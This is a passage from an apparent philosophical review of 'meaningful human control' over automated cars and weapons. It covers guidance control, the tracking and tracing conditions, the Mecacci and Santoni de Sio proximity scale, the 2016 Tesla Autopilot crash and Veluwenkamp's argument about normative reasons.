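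Both accounts apply to the woman who drives to the coast and means to arrive by noon. If, to use invented numbers, she would succeed on 90 of 100 Saturdays with ordinary variations in traffic and weather, her control over arriving by noon is 0.9 in Shepherd's sense. To find out whether she has guidance control, we would ask what she would do if her passenger fell seriously ill. If she would recognize this as a reason to turn back for a hospital, and would turn back, her driving is responsive to reasons in at least that respect.

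Another driver might have a compulsion to reach the sea. She also arrives by noon on 90 Saturdays out of 100, but she would drive past the hospital however ill her passenger was. She has as much of Shepherd's control over arriving by noon as the first woman, but she lacks guidance control. A learner who keeps stalling and taking wrong turnings might arrive on time on only 20 Saturdays, yet turn back without hesitation for a sick passenger. If a hypnotist had planted the whole trip in a driver's mind, she might arrive on time just as often, but the process behind the trip would not be her own.

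Shepherd could reply that plans often have branches. If the woman's plan is to reach the coast by noon unless somebody needs a doctor, turning back counts as following it. Such a plan covers the emergencies she has thought of. But it is partial, as Bratman says plans are. It won't mention most of the things that could give her reason to stop, and guidance control concerns those as well.

The accounts also differ over side effects. On Shepherd's view, a person controls an event only if her plan represents it as helping the plan along. The harm that Knobe's chairman does to the environment is therefore outside his control in this sense, although most people blame him for it. Guidance control is more useful here, because we can ask whether the chairman's way of making decisions could have responded to the harm as a reason against the programme. This doesn't refute Shepherd, who was trying to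 explain agency rather than blame, but it suggests that guidance control is the better starting point for working out who must answer for what a machine does.

### Why causing something intentionally is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a *compatibilist* theory, meaning one on which people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Compatibilists don't have to conclude that handing any decision to a machine ends responsibility. That conclusion might seem to follow if responsibility required a special human power to escape ordinary causes, as some philosophers think.

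But they also thought that older compatibilist theories required too little. Hobbes and Hume held, roughly, that a person acts freely when her action comes from her own desires and intentions and nobody forces her. Yet the actions of someone with a serious mental disorder may also come from her desires and intentions. Similarly, when a person works with a machine, her intentional actions may make a real difference to the outcome even though she is psychologically unable to react properly in the circumstances, or has a false idea of what the machine can do. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, may switch on a system they have misunderstood.

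The law gives another reason to ask for more. Strict liability may require only that a person caused the harm in a fairly simple way, but criminal responsibility usually also depends on what she knew and intended, and on whether she had the capacity and opportunity to act otherwise. If a government names an officer as responsible for an autonomous weapon without making sure these conditions hold, its decision will be unfair to the officer and hard to enforce in court.

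### From one person's mind to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond her brain, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on this view to apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to machines. If a device is part of the process through which people act, we can ask whether that whole process responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it.

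The "system" here is therefore much larger than the device. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that for an automated car it includes the people who operate the car, the traffic around it, and the social, legal and political arrangements for its use. So if a car can't deal safely with cyclists, its makers might improve its software, but the authorities could also increase human control by giving automated cars a separate lane, where they wouldn't meet cyclists.

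### Tracking

*Tracking* is the counterpart of reason-responsiveness. A system satisfies this condition if it is demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrated with a tennis match. Rain stops play in the Wimbledon final, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final instead. Some viewers see Roger Federer serving for the title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so their belief is true, and they have good grounds for it. But they don't know it, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

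Nozick required that a person would believe something if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Applied to a military system that has to detect children near a target, and extended to the reasons of the people who use it, the condition looks roughly like this:

1. If children were present, the system would register them.
2. If no children were present, the system would not register any.
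3. If the relevant people's moral reasons were different, the system would behave differently to match.

Since these statements are about what *would* happen, a good record doesn't prove them true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that had learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake. It did this by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

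Whether a device tracks something can also depend on what its users know. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a fuel gauge always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't.

No real detector gets every case right, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be. They don't say how to set it. Shepherd's method would help here because it requires the designer to state which circumstances she is counting and how closely the behaviour has to match. A car that responds properly to cyclists in 99 cases out of 100 on dry days may do much worse in fog, and a single average would hide the difference.

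### Tracing

*Tracing* is the counterpart of ownership. Philosophers already applied the idea to people who are responsible for something they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. If she was impaired because somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility traces back to that person.

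Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a machine meet two conditions. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the machine can do and what effects its use may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but assume that only the commanders are accountable for its use. The commanders accept that they are accountable, but for lack of training they overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person meets both conditions.

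The understanding can be hard to acquire. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, made a list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether civilians may be nearby, whether the weapon can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could judge all this merely because official procedures told them to.

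Kozlovski makes the same point about the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an automated Uber test car killed in 2018. Candidates for responsibility included the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the company and the legislators who had allowed the car on public roads. Declaring the test driver responsible would not be enough to satisfy the tracing condition. She would have needed suitable training and a car that made it feasible for her to step in.

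Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are not quite consistent about how much tracing demands. Their definition requires only that a person be *in a position* to understand their responsibility. But they also say that a weapon may escape human control if commanders don't feel that its actions are their own, and that tracing ensures there are people with the motivation to prevent harm. A commander who had every chance to understand their responsibility, and never thought about it, meets the definition but not the stronger requirement these remarks imply.

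In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person whose process responds to reasons also owns that process. But in the larger system, tracking and tracing can involve different people. An automated car might respond to the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic laws, while the only person who understands both the car and her own responsibility is an engineer. Both conditions then hold, but it is not obvious which of these people controls the car. Veluwenkamp avoids this problem by defining control as something a particular person has in a particular context.

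### Control without an act of controlling

Tracking is a match between a system's behaviour and somebody's reasons, and nobody has to do anything for the match to exist. A considerate man might turn his radio down whenever his neighbour has reason to want quiet. His behaviour would track her reasons very well, but she wouldn't be controlling the radio, and she might not even know he owns one.

In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell have insisted on an act of control, a "near-time decision" by a human being to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda disagreed. He argued that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are clearly to blame if they use it anywhere else.

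Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can be in control without acting directly on the outcome or being close to it in space or time. They disagreed with his assumption that existing procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them may still fail to meet the tracing condition. Wood adds that many anti-missile systems already work without a person's approval or supervision, so requiring a human decision about each attack would rule out weapons that few people object to.

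The reply is convincing about timing, and Bratman's theory supports it. The traveller who decided on Wednesday to fly home on Sunday still controls his trip even if he makes no new decision at the airport. But he can reconsider if the airport shuts. Someone who launches a weapon she can't recall has given up that option, so the weapon itself would have to respond to whatever would have made her change her mind. This is a good reason to want tracking when no one will be supervising.

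The reply doesn't show that control requires no act, because in each of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples somebody has done something earlier, such as deploying a weapon or getting drunk. The tracing condition partly supplies what the radio case lacks, since it requires a person who took part in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions, so they can admit that a system might satisfy the tracking condition without being under anyone's control. But they don't require that the system respond to certain reasons *because* of what that person did. Davidson's driver could have two reasons to turn left and act on only one. Similarly, a machine's behaviour may fit a person's reasons without her having made it do so.

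### Which reasons, and whose

Wood makes the opposite objection, that the tracking condition is too demanding. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it keeps the room at that temperature. Then a colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat can't detect that reason. Even a thermostat that learned to adjust the temperature to his clothing would make matters worse if he were wearing a thick sweater. Wood maintains that he still controls the thermostat and has simply failed to do what he ought to have done.

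Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this. They acknowledge that meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, they count the weapon as tracking her reasons, wrong as those are, and hold her fully to blame. By the same standard, the thermostat tracks Wood's reason for setting it, his own comfort. But if a system can satisfy the condition by serving whatever purpose its user has, "moral" and "relevant" add little to the definition. If it must instead respond to the reasons that ought to count, the commander's weapon fails the condition.

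The definition deliberately leaves open whose reasons count and which ones. The reasons must belong to human beings, who may be users, designers, programmers or legislators, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the rest can be settled only in the particular case. Kozlovski describes a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match. He also intends to get there safely and wouldn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed, so a car that followed only his wish to be home on time would not do what he wants. He may not mind if it ignores a stop sign that local drivers often overlook, but a car that followed all his preferences would then break the law.

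A theory of intention can help with the passenger's part of the problem. His intention to be home by kick-off is part of a larger plan, and on Bratman's account that plan already rules out some ways of getting there, so he need not give the car a separate instruction about every corner. Later work ordered people's intentions, plans and values on a *proximity scale*, according to how closely they bear on what the machine does. Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans are not, strictly speaking, reasons at all. The stop sign raises a different problem. However well the car's designers understood the passenger's plan, they would still have to decide whether his reasons or the legislators' should prevail.

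## 2020: ranking human reasons by their distance from the machine's behaviour

To choose between a passenger's reasons and those of a legislator, a designer needs some way to order them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, proposed ordering them by how closely each bears on what the machine does. The paper appeared online in November 2019 and in a journal issue the following year. It concerns *dual-mode* cars, which either a person or a computer can drive, and is the main paper to apply Bratman's theory of intention to human control.

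The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted to make it useful to engineers, who may choose reasons arbitrarily if they know only that they should track "relevant" ones. They also treated tracking as a matter of degree, so that a designer can ask how far a car meets the condition and how it could meet it better.

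### Three levels of driving

They began with a theory from traffic psychology, John Michon's 1985 division of the driver's task into three levels. The *strategic* level covers general trip planning, the *tactical* level covers manoeuvres, and the *operational* level covers handling the car. The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones. *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (Salvucci 2006) describes the levels as working together, as when a driver decides to make a turn and then controls the car through it. For the woman driving to the coast, choosing the inland road is strategic, overtaking a lorry is tactical, and turning the wheel is operational.

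Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derived from this theory a notion of control on which a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control once it responds to none of them. They thought this notion was too weak. She might count as controlling the car merely because it takes her to the right town, even if she neither understands nor can influence how it does so. The car's software would also count as a controller, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

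### From plans to norms

To get a more demanding notion, they turned to the philosophy of action. They matched Michon's strategic level to Bratman's distal intentions, which concern later action, and his operational level to proximal intentions, which concern action now. Michon also has a middle level, which Bratman lacks, but they saw both men as dividing a continuous range for different purposes. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives an example from the middle of the range. If a driver has a reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way she finds smooth.

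Both theories stop at one driver's plans, but a car on a public road also has to fit in with arrangements that other people have made. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore added rules and norms, drawing on a 1975 article by Raz, who suggested that these can be reasons for action too. Like plans, norms coordinate and structure what people intend from moment to moment. The resulting *proximity scale* places momentary intentions closest to the machine's behaviour, followed by plans, then norms and values.

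Different people typically hold the reasons at different points on the scale. Drivers' reasons tend to be near the car's behaviour, while governments express more distant ones through laws. Traffic lights and road signs also matter, because they reflect the intentions of the people who planned the roads. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reported some empirical support for this link between the type of reason and the person's proximity.

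Several reasons can explain one movement of a car. A car may steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, and she intends this because she is going home to rest before work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the accordion effect and credit it to Davidson. It is closer to Anscombe's series of answers to "Why?", because the accordion effect also includes results for which a person had no reason, and a scale made only of reasons cannot include them.

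### What proximity measures

A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. The intention to brake is proximal because it is close in time to the car's behaviour and explains that behaviour in fine detail. It usually can't be broken down into simpler reasons. The plan to drive home is more distal. It affects the car only through simpler reasons, such as taking a certain road, which in turn involves steering and braking at certain points.

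In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the two dimensions as distance in time and distance in meaning. They apply the scale to an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The intention to send a particular draft is proximal, and the norm of keeping unpublished work confidential is distal.

A person can have distal reasons without any matching proximal ones. Someone who takes a train plans to arrive at a certain time but forms no intentions about when the train should brake. Most people who want a car to take them home will likewise form no intentions about when it should brake.

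Proximity is relative, so only the order of the reasons matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a vehicle on Mars. Somebody on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater, and it responds about 14 minutes later. Suppose she had decided two hours earlier (an invented figure) to send the vehicle to a certain ridge. Without the delay, her plan would precede the vehicle's turn by 120 minutes and her intention to steer would coincide with it. With the delay, the plan precedes the turn by 134 minutes and the intention by 14. The intention is closer to the turn in both cases, and the gap between plan and intention is still 120 minutes.

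The delay doesn't change the order of reasons on the scale, but it can deprive the operator of control. If the vehicle is ten minutes from the crater, it will fall in before her instruction arrives. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't take the example this far, but it supports a conclusion they reach about cars. A vehicle that can't receive a person's momentary intentions in time has to respond to her plan instead, in this case by detecting the crater on its own.

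Ranking reasons by time can also give a different order from ranking them by complexity, and the paper gives no rule for combining the two. A man may have decided a week ago to turn left at a certain church, and a minute ago to spend the whole summer driving round Europe, so his older intention is the simpler one. Laws raise the same difficulty. A speed limit that a council introduced this morning is newer than last year's holiday plans, yet it belongs further from the machine's behaviour on the scale. For norms, generality seems to matter much more than time.

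### The Tesla crash of 2016

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to analyse a fatal accident. On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry's trailer. The lorry was turning left across the car's path, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

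He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for functions that together hold a set speed, brake for slower traffic ahead and keep the car in its lane. A driver who uses it has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last input came 1 minute 51 seconds and more than two miles before the collision, when he raised the set speed to 74 miles per hour. The limit was 65, but the software would have allowed up to 90 on that road. Autopilot neither braked nor warned him about the lorry, because Tesla had not designed it to identify traffic crossing the car's path.

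If the scale included only the driver's momentary intentions, the car would score well. It sped up when he chose a higher speed, and it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the same is true of a vintage car. The driver also had a plan to arrive safely, which by then conflicted with his intention to leave the driving to the car. The car responded to that intention but not to the plan. It could not detect the lorry or the fact that the driver was in no position to step in. They suggest that a better system would have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to its warnings.

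The accident report complicates this last point, because Autopilot already had a procedure for unresponsive drivers. It would display a message, sound a chime, then a louder one, and display a final message. If the driver still did nothing, it would stop the car in its lane and switch on the hazard lights. On this trip the first message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the sequence never went further. A driver could restart it just by touching the wheel. The NTSB considered this a poor test of attention, since driving is mainly a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

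So the car could respond to a driver who had stopped reacting, but not to one who had stopped watching and still answered the prompts. Tesla later changed the software so that repeated warnings turned off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. In the scale's terms, the new version treats repeated lapses as a sign that the driver's plan is in danger, even if he answers every prompt.

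### More automation and more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can increase human control. Cars already respond very reliably to pedals and steering wheels. To respond as reliably to a plan, a car needs better automation, so that it can recognise what the plan requires and act on it when the driver does not. Automation increases human control only if it makes the car more responsive to the relevant human reasons.

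The evidence from Florida partly supports them. The NTSB cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automated systems and at staying vigilant when they have little to do. Requiring a driver to supervise more closely therefore gives him more responsibility but not necessarily more control. A car that could detect crossing traffic would have served the Florida driver's plan better.

Better automation is one remedy. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers prevent such systems from operating in conditions they were not built for. Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and roads with entry and exit ramps, but the driver could switch it on where other vehicles might cross in front of him. If the software had blocked this, he would have had to drive himself and would have had good reason to watch the road. The car would have done less of the driving, but his plan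 to arrive safely would probably have been more likely to succeed.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can accept this, because they apply the tracking condition to the whole traffic system, not only the car. Their argument refutes the assumption that human control always falls as automation rises, but it doesn't show that a designer who wants more control should usually add more automation.

### Two rules, and two drivers on a foggy night

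To show how an engineer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a simple algorithm for a highly automated car:

1. A reason may guide the car only when nothing further out on the scale conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that pass rule 1, the car follows the one closest to its own behaviour.

They offered the algorithm only as an example, for still-imaginary technology, and said that other algorithms could implement other policies. This one puts safety and social rules ahead of the driver's freedom. Rule 1 works much like Bratman's filter of admissibility (they do not use the term), by which a person's existing plans rule out incompatible options.

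They then told two stories about the same accident site. Lucy is driving home through dense fog. Her expensive car has an autopilot, but she distrusts the technology and steers the car herself. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round a wrecked car she has not seen. Once past it, she pulls over to check whether anyone needs help.

John is going home at about the same time after working very late. He has the autopilot on and is listening to jazz. His car also steers round the wreck, and then slows down to pull over. John knows he has a duty to stop but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on and makes an emergency call. A recorded voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go to help, and he gets out.

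| Driver | More proximal reason | More distal reason | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucy | To steer the car herself | To get home safely | No conflict, so she steers |
| Lucy | To keep going straight ahead | To get home safely | The car swerves round the wreck |
| John | To accelerate away from the site | The legal duty to help | The pedals and wheel stop working |
| John | To go home without stopping | The legal duty to help | The car pulls over |

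The first row depends on what counts as a conflict, which the paper does not define. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that automated driving may sometimes be safer than manual driving. They say this would matter only if somebody, such as a government that had banned manual driving, had a more distal reason against it. But Lucy already has such a reason, since her own plan is to get home *safely*. If a conflict arises whenever a proximal intention makes a plan less likely to succeed, the car should have taken over as soon as she drove into the fog.

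Bratman's strong consistency offers a narrower test. Two intentions conflict if the person could not carry out both in a world where her beliefs are true. Lucy can steer by herself and still get home safely, so the test gives the result Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want in the first row. But her intention to keep going straight ahead also passes, because she believes that the road is clear. To get the right result in the second row, the car has to check consistency against its own information instead of her beliefs. It would then be correcting a mistake about the road, which is not the kind of fault in reasoning that Bratman's test identifies.

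The two rules also cover only part of what plans do. On Bratman's account, a plan poses problems about means as well as ruling out options. Lucy has no intention to swerve. Once rule 1 has excluded going straight ahead, her plan is the most proximal reason left, and the car itself has to find a way to carry it out. The algorithm rules out options but does not specify how to find means, even though Lucy is saved because the car finds one.

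### Plans that people can change

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not examine how far their rules depart from Bratman's theory. One departure is in how the rules treat changes of mind. Suppose Lucy starts to turn round halfway home because she hears that her mother is in hospital. Her intention to turn conflicts with her more distal plan to go home, so rule 1 blocks the turn.

A defender of the algorithm can reply that Lucy no longer has that plan, and that a car which tracks her reasons should take this into account. But the turn of the wheel may be the only evidence the car has, and it needs some way to distinguish a driver who has dropped her plan from one who is about to frustrate it by mistake, as Lucy was when she headed for the wreck. Bratman gave existing plans only limited priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio quote a summary by Mele which says that intentions "resist (to some extent)"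 reconsideration, but rule 1 contains no such limit.

A rule without exceptions works better against temptation. If a driver resolves in the morning to keep to the speed limit and feels like racing another car in the evening, she may be glad the next day that her car held her to her resolution. But on Bratman's view she would not be governing herself that evening, just as Ulysses was not when he was tied to the mast. A car that always enforces the driver's earlier plan may therefore protect her interests without leaving her in charge of the trip.

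### One person's plan and another person's law

Bratman requires consistency among a single person's intentions. It would be irrational for John to intend both to stop at the wreck and to drive past it. But John intends to drive past and the legislators intend drivers to stop, so neither need be irrational. A person's plan can take priority over her passing wishes partly because she made it for her own purposes. A law needs a different source of authority, such as democratic approval, and being general or distant from the car's behaviour doesn't provide it.

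Suppose a manufacturer has a long-term strategy of taking its customers past restaurants that pay for this. The strategy is more general and longer-standing than John's plan to be home by nine, but few people would conclude that his car should make the detour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could answer that the strategy is not a relevant reason. They say it is a normative question which reasons a car should track, and that reasonable people may disagree about it. But then somebody has to select the relevant reasons before ranking them on the scale.

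When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, her intention to cross is highly proximal, while John's plan to get home is more distal. By rule 1, the car should therefore favour John's plan. To avoid this result, the designers have to include a norm that protects pedestrians and rank it as more distal than any driver's plan. Acceptable results thus depend mostly on which norms people choose to rank as most distal.

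A reason's position on the scale can also depend on how we describe it. Lucy's wish to hold the wheel tonight is proximal. But if she believes that people should not hand driving over to machines, the same wish expresses one of her values, and values belong at the far end with the laws. It is then unclear whether even a ban on manual driving in fog would outrank it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that several people can control one car, and that a company, a society or a state can too. On this view, John's car is under human control because it responds to a legal duty that other people imposed. But John cannot drive it away, so he has lost control to the state and to the engineers who carried out its policy.

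This loss may be justified. Injured people have a strong claim to help, and John knows he ought to stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars that enforce this particular duty. Still, John does not stop intentionally, any more than a train passenger does when the train pulls into a station, and he deserves no credit for stopping. If another vehicle hit him as he stood in the fog, the people who chose the policy would have to answer for putting him there.

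The two philosophers later returned to the problem with the transport researcher Simeon Calvert in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023). They asked "who should control which part of the system", and considered democracy, individual autonomy and accountability as well as safety. They objected to automated cars that copy people's habit of ignoring speed limits, because the designers would then be overruling democratically backed laws.

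They also accepted that a driver may sometimes be right to break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a collision. A court can then ask her to justify what she did. The 2019 algorithm would sometimes prevent a driver from breaking a rule and justifying it afterwards. If John had a badly bleeding passenger, he would have an excellent reason to drive past the wreck, and a judge might well accept it. But the car would pull over, because his plan to reach a hospital is less general than the duty to stop.

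### Results that a driver foresees but does not intend

The scale uses Bratman's account of planning but leaves out his claim that people intentionally do some things they do not intend. If John drove past the wreck, he would know that he was leaving the victims without help, but he would not intend to. Their suffering is not part of his plan or of any momentary intention, so a car that tracked only his plans and intentions would not respond to it.

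Similarly, a driver in a hurry may knowingly soak a cyclist by going through a puddle. Soaking the cyclist is not among her reasons on the scale, but it can fall within the *motivational potential* of her intention to drive on, which covers whatever she could do intentionally in carrying out that intention. The designers could protect the cyclist by adding a norm against soaking cyclists, but the norm would not show that the driver's responsibility for the soaking comes from having foreseen it and driven on.

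This omission matters because supporters of meaningful human control want people to be answerable for what machines do. The scale uses Bratman's notion of intending, which he kept separate from questions of responsibility. The tracing condition therefore has to account for any blame the driver deserves for results she foresaw but did not intend. That condition requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

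### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Pacherie's three-level account of intention may suit driving better than Bratman's division into two. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, explains it with the example of picking up a pen. A person first forms a distal intention to take a pen from her desk. She then forms a proximal intention to take a particular pen that she can see. A motor intention guides the choice of a movement for grasping it.

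These levels correspond quite closely to Michon's. Planning a route involves distal intentions, and deciding to overtake the lorry ahead involves a proximal one, because the driver has to fit her plan to what she sees. Steering within a lane is more like grasping the pen. In Salvucci's computer model of a driver, steering depends on repeated glances at a point ten metres ahead, which shows the car's position in the lane, and a point further off, which shows how the road bends. The model turns the wheel slightly after each pair of glances. Hardly any driver forms a separate intention for each such correction, so Michon's operational level seems to fit motor intentions better than the proximal intentions Mecacci and Santoni de Sio matched it to.

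Pacherie's account also lets information travel upward. As Bridewell explains, a person who fails to grasp the pen may try another movement, choose another pen or change her plan. We also expect a driver who finds her usual road blocked to look for another route. Michon wanted models of driving to explain how control passes from one level to another at the right moment. In the two rules, by contrast, distal reasons constrain proximal ones, and nothing that happens at the proximal level can change a plan.

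In the Florida crash, the software was steering while the plan remained the driver's. When one attentive person both plans and steers, trouble on the road quickly affects what she is trying to do. With Autopilot on, the car had to detect the trouble and alert the driver, and it did neither. Linking the near end of the scale to the far end would also help when Lucy changes her mind. When she turned round to go to the hospital, the car could treat the movement of the wheel as evidence of a new plan and perhaps ask her where she wanted to go.

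## 2022 to 2026: intentions or good reasons as what a machine should follow

If a car asks Lucy where she wants to go when she turns round, it can change its route to fit her new plan. This design assumes that the car should follow her plan. Veluwenkamp (2022) rejected that assumption, arguing that intentions, plans and goals are not reasons, and that people can intend things they have no good reason to do. Designers who read the tracking condition as a demand to follow intentions and plans will therefore build machines that respond to the wrong things.

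His main example was the proximity scale, which ranks intentions, plans, norms and values as if they were all reasons. He found the same usage in a 2018 paper on lorry platoons by Simeon Calvert and others, who used "reasons" for anything that can motivate and explain what people do.

### An umbrella on a dry day

Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. This is her *motivating reason*, the reason she acts on. Veluwenkamp, following Davidson, identifies it with her belief and desire. A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts for or against an action, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. If it is going to rain, that fact is a normative reason for Alida to take the umbrella. If it stays dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

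In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida could be wrong about the weather or about what is a reason for what. He illustrates the second kind of mistake, which is moral or practical, by saying that she might fail to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. But then she would have a normative reason that doesn't move her, and he wanted to show the reverse, that someone can be moved by something that isn't a normative reason. A better example is a driver who goes through a puddle to soak a cyclist. She is right that the cyclist will get wet, but wrong to think that this is a reason to do it.

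The difference matters to engineers because better sensors can make up for a driver's mistakes about the facts but not for bad aims. Lucy meant to go straight ahead because she believed the road was clear, and the car's sensors corrected for her mistake. The wreck was a normative reason to swerve whatever she intended, which explains the car's behaviour more simply than any ranking of her intentions does. If a driver wants to soak cyclists, the designers have to judge her aims.

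The distinction applies across the proximity scale. A driver can be wrong that this is her exit or that working late will help her career.

Some philosophers hold that normative reasons depend on motivation. Veluwenkamp replied that several of them mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, so a machine that followed her actual motivations would still follow the wrong ones. He could say only that his argument assumes that reasons do not depend on actual motivations, which does not answer those who think they do.

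### What the addict cannot do

Veluwenkamp's main argument comes from the theories of responsibility on which the tracking condition is based. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are supposed to explain why people who act under hypnosis, or from an irresistible addiction, are not in control. A drug addict wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one, and this belief and desire cause her to take it. She is responding to her motivating reasons, but she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as the better life she would have. The reasons in these theories must therefore be normative, and if the tracking condition is plausible because of these theories, it must concern normative reasons too.

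This is convincing about people, but less convincing when extended to machines. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the process behind an action would lead the agent to recognise good reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. They can therefore hold a thief responsible because he could have responded to the reasons against stealing, even though he didn't. A driver and her car together meet the same standard when she can recognise a reason to turn back and the car would turn if she did. The car need not act on good reasons that she ignores. So Veluwenkamp's argument shows that the whole system must be *able* to respond to normative reasons, but not that the machine should follow them in place of its user's intentions.

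### If good reasons are the same for everyone

Veluwenkamp also identified a drawback of his own view. Philosophers distinguish *agent-relative* reasons, which refer to the person who has them, from *agent-neutral* reasons, which do not. If a man has a reason to visit a woman because she is *his* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If his reason is that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone should produce as much happiness as possible, so all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

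His argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any view on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

To support the first premise, he imagined a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it killed somebody unjustly, its admirable rule would not show who had to answer for the death. For the second, he quoted supporters of the framework, including Calvert and his co-authors, who wrote that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle fully responds to their intentions. The third premise is the central one. Suppose a car slows down near a school. If the children's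 safety is a reason for everybody, the car is tracking the reasons of the passenger, the designer and the operator simultaneously, and its behaviour doesn't show which of them controls it.

The difficulty is wider than Veluwenkamp suggests, because agent-relative reasons can coincide too. A father has a special reason to get his daughter home safely, and so does the teacher looking after her that afternoon. A car that takes her home safely acts in line with both reasons, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the father or the teacher is in control.

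Veluwenkamp saw three possible responses. Supporters of the framework could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many widely held moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. The third response, which he preferred, was to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that a machine respond to good reasons and to the facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is in control and responsible.

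This means a lot depends on tracing, which requires somebody to understand the machine and their own responsibility for it. A retired engineer may still understand a car perfectly and accept responsibility for its design when she can no longer change what it does. She may well have to answer for its faults, but it would be odd to say that she controls it.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues agree that tracking concerns normative reasons, but they want it to remain part of how responsibility is assigned. They return to the research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She has to keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution and make time for her students as their supervisor, whether or not she wants to. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that everybody shares, but she includes it in her instructions to the agent because of the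 positions she holds. Baum and colleagues conclude that the agent tracks *her* reasons, and that she is responsible because of her roles. They accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

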